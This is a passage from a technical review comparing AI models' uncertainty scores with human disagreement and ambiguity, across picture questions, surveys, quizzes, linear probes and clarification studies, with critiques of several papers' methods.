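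The models' larger error on photographs comes partly from wrong answers, which a distribution error cannot separate from wrong levels of doubt. When most people said that the photograph contradicted the statement, the models gave the same answer in only 4% to 42% of cases. These missed contradictions do not explain all of the larger error, because all thirteen models were also further from people's answers on photographs when Riedler and colleagues looked only at items whose photograph version had a neutral majority.

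### Picture questions with free answers

Lan, Frassinelli and Plank (2024), in *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement*, extended the comparison to questions without a short list of labels. In VQA 2.0, a large set of questions about photographs, ten people answer each question in their own words and mark their confidence as "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers tested two models, LXMERT and the newer and more accurate BEiT3, on questions not used in their training. They excluded questions with unanimous answers, which left 15,408 for LXMERT and 3,248 for BEiT3.

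They converted the three confidence ratings into 1, 0.5 and 0.01, averaged the ratings for each answer, and then averaged over the different answers to get a confidence score for each question. They sorted the questions by this score into three equal groups. Under the data set's usual accuracy rule, an answer gets full credit if at least three of the ten people gave it, and partial credit if one or two did. Besides the distribution error, they reported the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, Σᵢ hᵢ ln(hᵢ/mᵢ), where h is the human distribution and m the model's. It becomes very large if a model gives almost no probability to an answer that a sizeable share of people gave.

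| Human uncertainty | BEiT3: accuracy | distribution error | divergence | LXMERT: accuracy | distribution error | divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.921 | 0.455 | 2.150 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 2.237 |
| Medium | 0.845 | 0.437 | 1.544 | 0.675 | 0.450 | 1.786 |
| High | 0.759 | 0.416 | 1.408 | 0.576 | 0.439 | 1.634 |

Accuracy falls as people become less sure, as expected. Surprisingly, distribution error and divergence from people's answers fall too, so the models seem to match people best where people are least sure. The differences in distribution error are small, especially for LXMERT, but the divergence falls by more than a quarter for both models. Lan and colleagues argue that on easier questions the models learn only the most popular answer. On harder ones, they say, people's confidence is spread more smoothly over more answers, which helps the models give weight to several.

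### A human distribution that ignores the number of votes

The result may come from how they built the human distribution. Each answer's weight is the average confidence of the people who gave it, regardless of how many people did. *Human Uncertainty-Aware Data Selection and Automatic Labeling in Visual Question Answering* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with other co-authors, states this definition as a formula. To compare these weights with a model's probabilities, one has to divide them by their sum.

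Suppose eight people answer "green", one "yellow" and one "blue", and all ten are confident. The vote shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.64 nats. If answers are weighted by average confidence instead, each gets a third of the weight, because the average is 1 for all three. The entropy is then 1.10 nats, the maximum for three answers. If the eight had answered "green" but marked their confidence as "maybe", green would get a weight of 0.2 and the other two answers 0.4 each.

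In one of the paper's examples, the answers are these three colours. Green was the most popular, but the human distribution gave all three similar weights, and Lan and colleagues fault the models for putting nearly all their probability on green. The real vote shares might have been closer to the models' predictions than to those weights.

Averaging flattens the human distribution most where people are surest. In the low-uncertainty group, questions had about three different answers, and the average confidence score was 0.98 out of a possible 1. If three answers average 0.98, their scores add up to 2.94, and none can be below 0.94 because none can exceed 1. Each answer's share of the total must then lie between 0.32 and 0.34, however the votes were divided. The human distribution is therefore almost perfectly even on the easier questions, contrary to the explanation Lan and colleagues give.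 In the high-uncertainty group, where the average score was 0.64, the shares can differ more.

This alone could produce the surprising pattern. Consider a model that reproduces the vote shares exactly on two questions:

| | People are sure | People are unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for each answer | 8, 1, 1 | 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| Vote shares and model's probabilities | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |
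| Average confidence for each answer | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.75, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Human distribution by average confidence | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.29, 0.24, 0.16, 0.16, 0.16 |
| Distribution error | 0.47 | 0.21 |

The model matches the votes perfectly on both questions, but it appears to match people much better on the second. Its error of 0.47 on the first is slightly above BEiT3's actual average of 0.455 for the low-uncertainty group. The published distances therefore can't show that models match people best where people are least sure. Recalculating the distances with vote shares would test this claim directly, and the votes are public.

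On ChaosNLI, where the human distribution consists of actual vote shares, the pattern is the opposite. Kohli divided the test items into thirds by vote entropy. For the DeBERTa model trained on majority labels, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the votes rose from 0.158 on the clearest third to 0.222 on the middle third and 0.299 on the most contested. The tasks and models differ too much for this to refute the picture result, but it makes the flattened human distribution a more likely explanation for that result.

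The labels "low", "medium" and "high" also exaggerate how unsure people were. In the follow-up, Lan and colleagues criticise the division into groups of equal size because people are confident about most questions. They instead divide the range of scores into equal intervals. Under the new boundaries, the average question in the old medium group, with a score of 0.86, has low uncertainty, and the average question in the old high group has medium uncertainty. Free answers also complicate the comparison, since "blue" and "blue and gray" count as separate answers even when two people see the same thing.

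### Calibrating the picture models

Lan and colleagues also applied temperature scaling in two ways, once to minimise calibration error against VQA accuracy and once to bring the models closer to the human distribution:

| | Temperature | Distribution error | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT3, unscaled | 1 | 0.436 | 1.701 |
| BEiT3, calibrated to accuracy | 0.6 | 0.488 | 3.232 |
| BEiT3, calibrated to people | 2.0 | 0.340 | 0.647 |
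| LXMERT, unscaled | 1 | 0.448 | 1.886 |
| LXMERT, calibrated to accuracy | 1.05 | 0.442 | 1.771 |
| LXMERT, calibrated to people | 2.0 | 0.354 | 0.731 |

Calibrating BEiT3 to accuracy more than halved its calibration error, from 0.094 to 0.039, but moved its answer distributions further from those of people. LXMERT's calibration error hardly changed, and its distributions moved slightly closer to those of people. Lan and colleagues conclude that ordinary calibration still works for somewhat weaker models but not for the strongest.

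The temperatures suggest a simpler explanation that does not depend on the strength of the model. The human distribution is very flat, so calibrating to accuracy can improve or worsen a model's match with people, depending on whether the model starts out overconfident or underconfident. BEiT3 was underconfident under a lenient accuracy rule that gives full credit to an answer given by three people in ten, so a temperature of 0.6 sharpened its probabilities and moved them further from the human distribution. RoBERTa was overconfident on ChaosNLI, so a temperature of 1.05 flattened its probabilities slightly and brought them a little closer.

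The large improvement at a temperature of 2.0 is also doubtful, because the target is flatter than the votes. The model that gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the colour question matches the votes. At a temperature of 2, its probabilities become 0.59, 0.21 and 0.21. Its distance from the target's equal weights falls from 0.47 to 0.25, which looks like better alignment, but its distance from the votes rises from zero to 0.21.

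## Language models against survey answers and quiz responses

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one, such as the letter B) in its vocabulary, so researchers have to decide which tokens count towards its uncertainty. Kyle Moore, Jesse Roberts and their co-authors tried many measures of uncertainty in three studies, which compared open language models with people on opinion surveys, quizzes and reading tests. In the second study, several measures correlated above 0.5 with human disagreement in every model. In the third, the match was mostly much weaker. The number of answer options, which varied from question to question in the surveys, may explain much of the difference.

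### One question, several scores

Suppose a survey question has four options labelled A to D, and a model gives these probabilities for the token that comes after "Answer:".

| A | B | C | D | line break | "The" | 50 other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.001 each |

*Choice entropy* keeps only the option labels and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Here they become 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, with an entropy of 1.213 nats. *Vocabulary entropy* uses every token without rescaling, which gives 1.874 nats.

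*Top-k entropy* is the entropy of the k most probable tokens after their probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. With k = 5, these tokens are the four labels and the line break, and the entropy is 1.427 nats. *Nucleus size* is the smallest number of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. It is 5 for p = 0.9 and 2 for p = 0.5. The simplest score is the *top-token probability*, 0.40, which is softmax confidence over the whole vocabulary.

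Vocabulary entropy and choice entropy can disagree about the same question. If a model is certain of option A but may start its response with either the letter or a line break, its vocabulary entropy is high and its choice entropy is near zero. The weakness of choice entropy is that it ignores all probability outside the four labels, even when the labels share only 1% of the total.

### From 38 survey questions to 2,998

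Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty*, began with 38 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so a model can't differ from people merely because it knows more or less than they do. Each question had between 5,079 and 30,861 respondents, so the share of people choosing each answer is known far more precisely than it would be from a few annotators. The models came from the Llama and Mistral families and had at most 8 billion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts during training.

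Top-k entropy with k = 10 matched human disagreement most closely, although less well in the larger models. A regression that combined several measures reached a correlation of about 0.5 on questions left out of the fitting. With 38 questions, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.21 to 0.71, so the study was too small to rank the measures reliably or to establish a trend with model size.

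Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025), in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with 2,998 questions from the Roper Center, a polling archive. They removed answers such as "don't know" and rescaled the remaining percentages to add up to 100. Choice entropy, vocabulary entropy and top-k entropy (at every k they tried, from 5 to 100) each had a Pearson correlation with human entropy above 0.5 in all ten models. The correlation for top-token probability was inconsistent and did not reach 0.3 in at least one model.

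The models were much worse at predicting the answers themselves. Their first choice was the most popular human answer on 27% to 43% of the questions. Moore and colleagues put the chance rate at about 26.5% and conclude that every model except the smallest beat it. But 26.5% is 1 divided by the average number of options, 3.77, which gives the chance rate only if every question has the same number of options. If 41% of the questions had two options and 59% had five, the average would still be 3.77, but random guesses would match the most popular answer 32% of the time. Three of the ten models scored below 32%.

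The models' full rankings of the options matched people's no better. The researchers measured this with the normalised Kendall distance, the share of option pairs that the model and people put in opposite order. A random order averages 0.5, and the models averaged between 0.44 and 0.51.

A model can match people's entropy without ranking the answers as they do. Still, it is odd that models that barely distinguish popular answers from unpopular ones are good at predicting which questions divide people. They may have needed only the number of options, which is visible in every prompt.

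### What the number of options can do

With K options, entropy can't exceed ln K, which is 0.69 nats for two options and 1.61 for five. Human and model entropy therefore both tend to be higher on questions with more options, even if the content of the question has no influence on the model's probabilities. The table shows four invented questions and a model that gives every option the same probability.

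| Options | Human answers | Human entropy, in nats | Model's entropy, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50%, 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 90%, 10% | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 40%, 30%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 1.418 | 1.609 |
| 5 | 80%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.778 | 1.609 |

Pearson's correlation between the last two columns is 0.75, although the model has no information about what people think. Among questions with the same number of options, the model's entropy is constant, so the correlation disappears. Dividing each entropy by ln K also removes the correlation in this example, because the model's value is then 1 on all four questions.

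In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey. People's answers about their sex are split almost evenly, while most people answer no when asked if they have given birth in the past year. Yet each model's answers to these two questions had surprisingly similar normalised entropies.

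When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over different orders of the options, base models, which are trained only to predict text, had a normalised entropy of about 1 on every question. With a single order, as in the Roper study, entropies were often lower because the models tended to favour the option labelled A, but they still varied much less between questions than human entropies did. A roughly constant normalised entropy is enough to create the artefact, because it makes a model's plain entropy a roughly fixed fraction of ln K.

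The effect could account for the whole Roper correlation. Suppose a survey has equal numbers of questions with two, three, four and five options, and people's normalised entropy averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, whatever the number of options. If a model's normalised entropy were constant, its plain entropy would then have a correlation of 0.74 with people's plain entropy.

The artefact might also explain why top-token probability did worse than entropy. If a model always gives 0.7 to its favourite option and divides the rest equally, its entropy is 0.611 nats with two options and 1.027 with five, while its top probability stays the same. Singh and Pakrashi tested image classifiers with a fixed number of classes, and confidence and entropy had almost identical correlations with human votes. The large gap between the two measures on the Roper questions suggests that the number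 of options accounted for some of the difference.

Neither of the 2025 papers reports a correction for the number of answer options. Both define entropy without dividing by ln K, and neither gives separate results by number of options. The normalisation described in the Roper paper only rescales percentages and token probabilities. The code might include an unreported adjustment, so it is unclear how much of the correlation above 0.5 reflects human disagreement. Calculating the correlation separately for each number of options would answer this.

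### Quiz questions with four options

The third study mostly avoids the problem because Moore and colleagues divided entropies by the logarithm of the number of outcomes, and the questions in two of their three sets of human answers always have four options. They tested 30 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and used Spearman's correlation.

| Task | Questions | Options | Human measure | Match with model uncertainty |
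|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 421 | 4 | Vote entropy | Clear, weak to moderate |
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 421 | 4 | Response time | Sporadic |
| General knowledge, free answers | 421 | None | Response time | Almost none |
| Reading comprehension | 504 | 4 | Vote entropy | Sporadic |
| Opinions and preferences | 8,724 | About 5 on average | Vote entropy | Consistent, very weak |

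The general-knowledge result is the best evidence in the three studies that language models share some of people's uncertainty, because the number of options can't have produced it. ProtoQA's opinion questions are the most similar to the Roper survey, but they showed almost no match, as one would expect if differing option counts had inflated the earlier correlations.

ProtoQA tests that explanation imperfectly, however, because its questions imitate the television quiz *Family Feud*. Survey respondents supplied the answers, such as "umbrella" and "sunscreen" for something that might protect you from the sun at the beach, while the models had to pick from a lettered list. The prompts also began with two solved factual questions, one of them about the chemical symbol for gold. These examples may bias a model toward answering as if there were a single correct answer, even when the next question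 is a matter of taste.

The results are "consistent" on ProtoQA and "sporadic" on reading comprehension partly because ProtoQA has more questions. Before correction for multiple tests, a correlation of 0.021 is significant with ProtoQA's 8,724 questions, but the reading test has only 504, so a correlation there has to reach 0.087. A correlation that is significant in every model on ProtoQA could therefore be weaker than one that often misses significance on the reading test.

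For free answers, Moore and colleagues averaged the uncertainty scores over all the tokens a model wrote, averaged them over the part containing the answer, or used the first token's score alone. Only Falcon 3 10B's uncertainty correlated significantly with people's, and the correlation disappeared when they left out the text after the answer. The free format may be only part of the reason for the missing correlation, because the human measure also changed. Free answers had response times but no vote shares, and response times had correlated with model uncertainty only sporadically even in the multiple-choice version.

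### What instruction tuning changes

Half of the 30 models are base models, and the other half are the same models after *instruction tuning*, further training that teaches a model to follow requests and hold a conversation. On the multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, the tuned versions matched human disagreement less well by nearly every measure. The researchers compared each base model with its tuned counterpart using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the direction of each difference and its rank by size, and found a strong effect. Tuning also made many of the measures less well calibrated on these questions.

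Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, offer a likely reason. They had 45 models predict how groups of people answered questions from 20 surveys and experiments, and scored the predictions as follows:

S = 100 · (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

Here P is the human distribution, Q is the model's prediction, U gives every option the same probability, and TVD is the total variation distance, the same quantity as the distribution error of Baan and colleagues. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one that spreads probability evenly scores 0. The denominator is zero when people are evenly split, so Hu and colleagues replaced it with its average over each data set.

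Across 13 pairs of base and tuned models, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank as human disagreement grew, and tuning lowered the score when the normalised entropy of human answers was above about 0.8. The correlation between human entropy and the change in score was −0.94, but it was calculated from averages over groups of questions, and individual questions must be far more scattered.

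Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by what each stage of training rewards. A base model does well if it gives some probability to every answer that occurs in its training text. Tuning on human preferences rewards a model for concentrating on one preferred answer, which suits questions with a consensus but removes minority answers from questions without one. Greater certainty alone would not lower a rank correlation, so the drop that Moore and colleagues found means that tuning also changes which questions a model is most uncertain about.

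Part of the loss may appear only in token probabilities. Hu and colleagues read these directly from the base models, but asked the tuned models to write out percentages, because written percentages came much closer to the human answers. Moore and colleagues used token probabilities for both kinds of model. A tuned model might still be able to describe how opinion divides when its next-token probabilities have become too concentrated to show it.

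### Larger and newer models

Neither the Roper study nor the 2026 study found that larger models match human uncertainty better, although factual accuracy rose with size in the 2026 study. Their largest models had only 8 and 13 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues tested open models with up to 405 billion parameters and several commercial models, and the SimBench score generally rose with size within each family. The highest score was 40.8, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

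This is consistent with the lack of a size trend in the entropy correlations. The SimBench score depends on giving the right probability to each answer, so a larger model can improve by learning which answers are popular without getting better at telling which questions divide people. A correlation between entropies measures only how well a model does the latter.

In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 tracked human uncertainty about as well as two small open models. Each model labelled the emotion in each of 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times, choosing from the same 28 labels each time, and the entropy of its labels served as its uncertainty. The Spearman correlation with human label entropy was 0.228 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.204 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.235 for Qwen3-8B and 0.219 for Llama 3.1 8B,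 a model from 2024.

A much smaller RoBERTa model trained on the same collection of comments reached a correlation of 0.471. The human entropies are imprecise because each comment had only three to five annotators, but RoBERTa's result suggests that this imprecision doesn't explain the low correlations of the other four models. The comparison may overstate RoBERTa's advantage, since some of the 2,000 comments could have been in its training data.

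Riedler and colleagues found about the same median correlation on captions, with three fixed answers. So when the number of options is constant, recent models have correlations of around 0.2, less than half of what the Roper study found when the number varied. None of these entropy comparisons covers the strongest models of 2026; GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the smaller, cheaper members of their families.

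### What a probe finds inside a model

A model's output might also reveal only part of the relevant information it contains. To test this, Moore and colleagues recorded the activations in each layer at the last token of every general-knowledge prompt. They then trained a *linear probe*, a regression that predicts human uncertainty from these activations:

predicted human uncertainty = b + Σⱼ wⱼaⱼ

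where aⱼ is one activation and the weights wⱼ and the constant b come from the training. They fitted each probe on nine tenths of the questions, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every question had been in a test group. In Gemma 2 9B, the predictions from the best layer had a correlation of about 0.6 with human vote entropy, compared with 0.32 for the best measure based on the model's output. Probes also beat the output measures in every other model.

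The probe had not seen the test questions, so the result shows that the activations contain information about which questions divide people, and that a weighted sum can extract it. It does not show that the model uses this information when it answers. The comparison with 0.32 also favors the probe, which was trained on human answers to hundreds of similar questions, while the output measures had no training. A fairer comparison would fit a regression to the output measures too, as the Pew study did.

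A probe can also succeed by picking up simple features of the text, such as rare names or specialist topics. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, checked for this with about 4,000 problems from a mathematics competition, whose difficulty is known from students' results. Their probes predicted that difficulty with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. A formula that used only the words in each problem, without any activations, already reached 0.72 to 0.74. Moore and colleagues report no such baseline, so word choice could account for much of their 0.6 as well. (Difficulty is also a different quantity from disagreement. If everyone gives the same wrong answer, the question is hard but the vote entropy is zero.)

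The same experiment suggests that a model can contain information about what people find difficult separately from information about what it finds difficult itself. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict how often a model would solve each problem, the correlations were only 0.40 to 0.64. When they had one model, GPT-OSS-20B, reason more before answering, the correlation between the probe's prediction of the model's difficulty and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. A probe trained on human answers may therefore reveal what the model has learned about people, or about the sort of text that describes hard problems, but little about the model's own uncertainty.

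Unlike the output measures, probes for human difficulty improve with model size. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained such probes on 60 models, and the correlation on the competition problems rose from about 0.82 in small models to nearly 0.89 in the largest, with around 70 billion parameters. Larger models may therefore hold more information about what people find hard without their answer probabilities reflecting it, although the two findings come from different tasks.

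An intervention can show whether such information affects a model's behaviour. While Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved mathematics problems, Lugoloobi and Russell shifted its activations along the direction their probe had found. A shift towards "easy" made its solutions shorter and more often correct, so the direction has some influence on what the model writes. They measured accuracy but not uncertainty. The corresponding test for the quiz questions would be to shift a model's activations towards high human disagreement and see whether its choice entropy rises.

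## Language models on ambiguous questions

The quizzes and surveys mostly came with fixed lists of options. Questions that people type to a chatbot have no such list, and a model's probability can spread over several answers because the model doesn't know the answer, the question has several right answers, or the question leaves out what it is about. Goloburda, Nakov and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested sixteen uncertainty scores in all three cases. When a question had several right answers, the scores rose even if the model gave one of them. Unclear questions got lower scores than clear questions that the model answered wrongly.

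### Three versions of each question

Goloburda and colleagues started from factual questions with several correct answers. GPT-5 rewrote each one in three ways, and graduate students checked and corrected the results. The first version has only one correct answer, so any uncertainty should come from missing knowledge. The second asks for any one of the correct answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third removes an essential detail from the first version. For example, a question about a language of the Jammu region becomes one about a language of "that region". GPT-5 was poor at writing these unclear versions, and the students had to edit 218 of 592 and reject 26. The final set has 539 questions in all three versions.

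The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. Five of the sixteen scores use token probabilities, five measure how much repeated samples of an answer differ in meaning, and five combine the two. The last is the model's stated probability that its answer is right.

To compare the scores, the researchers discarded the most uncertain answers first, up to 75% of them, and tracked the accuracy of the rest. The *prediction rejection ratio* summarises the result:

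PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

Each A is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of answers discarded. A is 1 for a score that ranks every wrong answer to be discarded before any right one, and 0 for random discarding. For unclear questions, only a request for clarification or a refusal counted as right. The table shows A for four of the scores, averaged over the five models.

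| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus unclear questions | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Disagreement between samples | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

*Sequence probability* is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the whole answer. *Semantic entropy* groups sampled answers by meaning and takes the entropy over the groups. On average, all sixteen scores did best when missing knowledge was the only problem and dropped when it was not. The five scores that need only the model's text showed the same drop on two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6.

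### Many right answers raise the score

Suppose someone asks a model to name an animal that lives in the desert, and the model has learned ten equally good answers. If it gives each a probability of 1/10, the sequence score for "camel" is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If another question has only one correct answer and a model gives it a probability of 1/10, that answer gets the same score, although the model will usually answer wrongly. Repeated sampling does not distinguish the two cases either, because two samples from the first model name the same animal only one time in ten.

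The effect was strongest in the larger models. GPT-4.1's stated confidence had a ratio of 0.855 on questions with one right answer and 0.295 on questions with several. Four of the sixteen scores improved slightly for Llama 3.1 8B, and seven did for Qwen 2.5 14B. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may know only one of the valid answers and repeat it, which keeps its probability concentrated on that answer.

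The questions came from the data set introduced in *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024). *MAQA* had reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that entropy and agreement between samples still estimate a model's uncertainty well when a question has several answers. The wording of the questions may explain the difference. The original questions usually ask for all the answers, so a model that knows both factions in the English Civil War should list both every time. If it is asked for just one, its answer will vary between samples.

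Whether the raised score differs from human uncertainty depends on how human uncertainty is measured. Ten people asked to name a desert animal would also give different answers, so their vote entropy would be high, like the model's, but they would all be sure that camels live in the desert.

### Unclear questions leave the score low

Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. If r stands for a reading of the question x, a model's probability for an answer y is

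p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(y | r, x)

Suppose the model gives the 2016 film a probability of 0.98 and has no uncertainty about either cast. "Scarlett Johansson" then has a probability of 0.98 and a sequence score of 0.02 nats. Ten samples would all give her name about 82% of the time, and most further samples would also assume the 2016 film. Token probability and agreement between samples don't reveal the ambiguity because both measure the spread of p(y | x), which is small when one reading dominates.

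If the model instead gave each film a probability of 0.5, the score would rise to 0.69 nats. A model asked to name one of two factions in the English Civil War would get the same score if it gave each a probability of 0.5, even though either answer would be correct and the question needs no clarification. So even when the score rises for an unclear question, it does not indicate whether the system should answer or ask for clarification.

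A person who hears "When was that building constructed?" with no building in sight would normally ask which one. They are unsure what the speaker means, and knowing more construction dates would not help. A score computed from answers alone doesn't separate this kind of uncertainty from uncertainty about the date itself.

A model that has learned about only one *Jungle Book* film may be certain of its answer to a question that could refer to more than one. Tang and colleagues distinguish the correct answers that a question allows from those that a particular model can give. To find the latter, they ask the model for all plausible answers, have it write a clarified question for each, and keep the answers that it gives again when asked that question. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, larger models could give more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of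 giving them all.

GPT-4.1's sequence probability and stated confidence both respond to ambiguity, but its stated confidence responds much less to ambiguity than to mistakes. GPT-4.1 answered 511 of the 539 clear questions correctly and never asked for clarification on the unclear ones, so its published results show how well each score separates unclear questions from correctly answered clear ones. In a random pair with one question of each kind, sequence probability rates the unclear one as more uncertain about 73% of the time. Stated confidence does so about 65% of the time, although it picks out wrong answers to clear questions 92% of the time.

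The five models asked for clarification on 0% to 3.5% of the unclear questions. The prompt required a one-sentence response containing only the answer, which discourages asking for clarification, so these rates are weak evidence of what the models would do in an ordinary conversation.

Models also asked few questions when they were allowed to. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person tells a model which of 24 similar pieces to place. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of the instructions and GPT-5 on 16.7%. In recorded games, the probabilities of the tokens for the chosen action averaged 0.97, but only 53% of the placements were correct. When the researchers asked models for a probability for each piece, vaguer instructions raised the entropy of those probabilities from 1.29 to 2.77 nats. Pieces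 that were easy to confuse with the right one raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but hardly changed the stated uncertainty.

Instructing models to ask when they are uncertain helps only some of them. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, gave this instruction to models that had to pick one of three colour grids from a person's description. Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked a question on 24% of the items. Its sampled answers had agreed with each other 87% of the time on those items, compared with 91% overall, so whether it asked had little to do with how much its answers varied. GPT-5-mini asked less often, but mostly on harder items.

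### Telling an error predictor which questions are ambiguous

If several valid answers raise the score, a system that knows a question is ambiguous could discount a high one. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this with small networks that predict from uncertainty scores whether a language model's answer is wrong. In one design, they trained a predictor E_a for ambiguous questions and another, E_u, for unambiguous ones, and combined them:

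prediction = (1 − a) · E_u + a · E_a

The variable *a* represents ambiguity and is either the data set's own label (0 or 1) or the probability of ambiguity from a separate classifier. One example asks how many levels *Pac-Man* has. Both 256 and 21 count as correct, since the game stops getting harder after level 21. A predictor based on semantic entropy alone gave a 73.8% chance of error, while a version that used estimated ambiguity gave 0.0%.

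The table shows prediction rejection ratios for Qwen3-14B with the combined predictor. Humans labeled the ambiguity of questions in AmbigQA, while a language model labeled it in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions.

| Data set and scores used | No ambiguity information | Data set's labels | Estimated ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| AmbigQA, six scores together | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
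| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA, six scores together | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |
| TriviaQA, mutual information | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |

Ambiguity information helps in most rows, but the larger gains probably come from other information in the ambiguity estimates. On TriviaQA, the mutual information score, which measures how much a model's answer depends on its earlier answers, improves greatly with the estimates but not with the labels. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label. A likelier explanation for such a large gain is that the ambiguity classifier draws on other uncertainty scores, so its estimate also carries information about errors that mutual information lacks. The human labels on AmbigQA give a cleaner measure of what knowing about ambiguity adds. They improve results by 0.015 to 0.068,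 and by 0.020 when the predictor already has all six scores.

The most dramatic results, ratios of about 0.97, come from a third data set and mean little. The data set consists of yes-or-no questions, and it labels a question "ambiguous" when the evidence conflicts and both answers count as correct. Anyone who knows that a question has this label therefore knows that the model cannot get it wrong. Only about 18 of the 100 test questions had a single correct answer.

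The uncertainty scores were nearly useless for detecting ambiguity. On AmbigQA, semantic entropy from Llama 3.1 8B ranked an ambiguous question above an unambiguous one only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached 73%.

### Estimating ambiguity in medical questions

*Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also used internal activations for medical questions. GPT-4o rewrote clear exam questions as vague ones by leaving out details, using less precise words or adding a mild contradiction. One question described a 23-year-old woman in week 22 of pregnancy and gave her temperature, blood pressure and examination results. The rewrite described a pregnant woman who "feels pain while urinating". Two people checked 200 of the rewrites and judged 96% to be ambiguous.

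The researchers trained a linear probe, the method that Moore and colleagues applied to quiz questions, on a few hundred pairs of clear and vague questions. It outputs a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for vaguer questions. The probe does not need a generated answer, so it can trigger a request for details before the model gives advice. When a user asked what to put on an itchy rash, the score was 0.82. It fell to 0.39 after the user added that the rash had appeared the day before, after they used a new lotion, and that there was no swelling or fever.

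Across four open models and three test sets, the probe ranked the vague question above the clear one in 89% to nearly 100% of random pairs. Sequence probability did so in 48% to 64% of pairs, and semantic entropy in 45% to 62%. Asking the model to rate the question's clarity gave the right order in 44% to 83%.

Part of the probe's success may come from how the questions were written. The vague versions tend to be shorter, with fewer numbers and technical terms, and one model wrote them all. The probe could have learned to recognise that style, and Liu and colleagues report no comparison with a classifier given only length or word choice. Staliūnaitė and colleagues raise the same concern about an earlier study that compared original questions with rewritten ones. On AmbigQA, which uses questions that people asked and that were not rewritten in this way, activations from Llama 3.1 8B reached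 73%, whereas the medical probe reached 99% with the same model on one test set.

Liu and colleagues also replaced each vague question that the probe flagged with its clear original, as if the user had supplied the details. Accuracy rose by 5 to 18 percentage points, averaging 9.5. But every question in this test was vague, so a system that always asked for details would probably have done at least as well.

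### Ambiguity labels and what people do

The three main studies use labels as the standard for ambiguity. Graduate students approved the unclear questions in *Why Don't You Know?*, annotators labelled AmbigQA, and language models labelled TriviaQA and the medical set. None of these labels records whether people who tried to answer a question felt unsure, hesitated or asked what it meant. The results therefore show how well scores match judgements about whether a question is ambiguous, which may differ from the uncertainty of people answering it.

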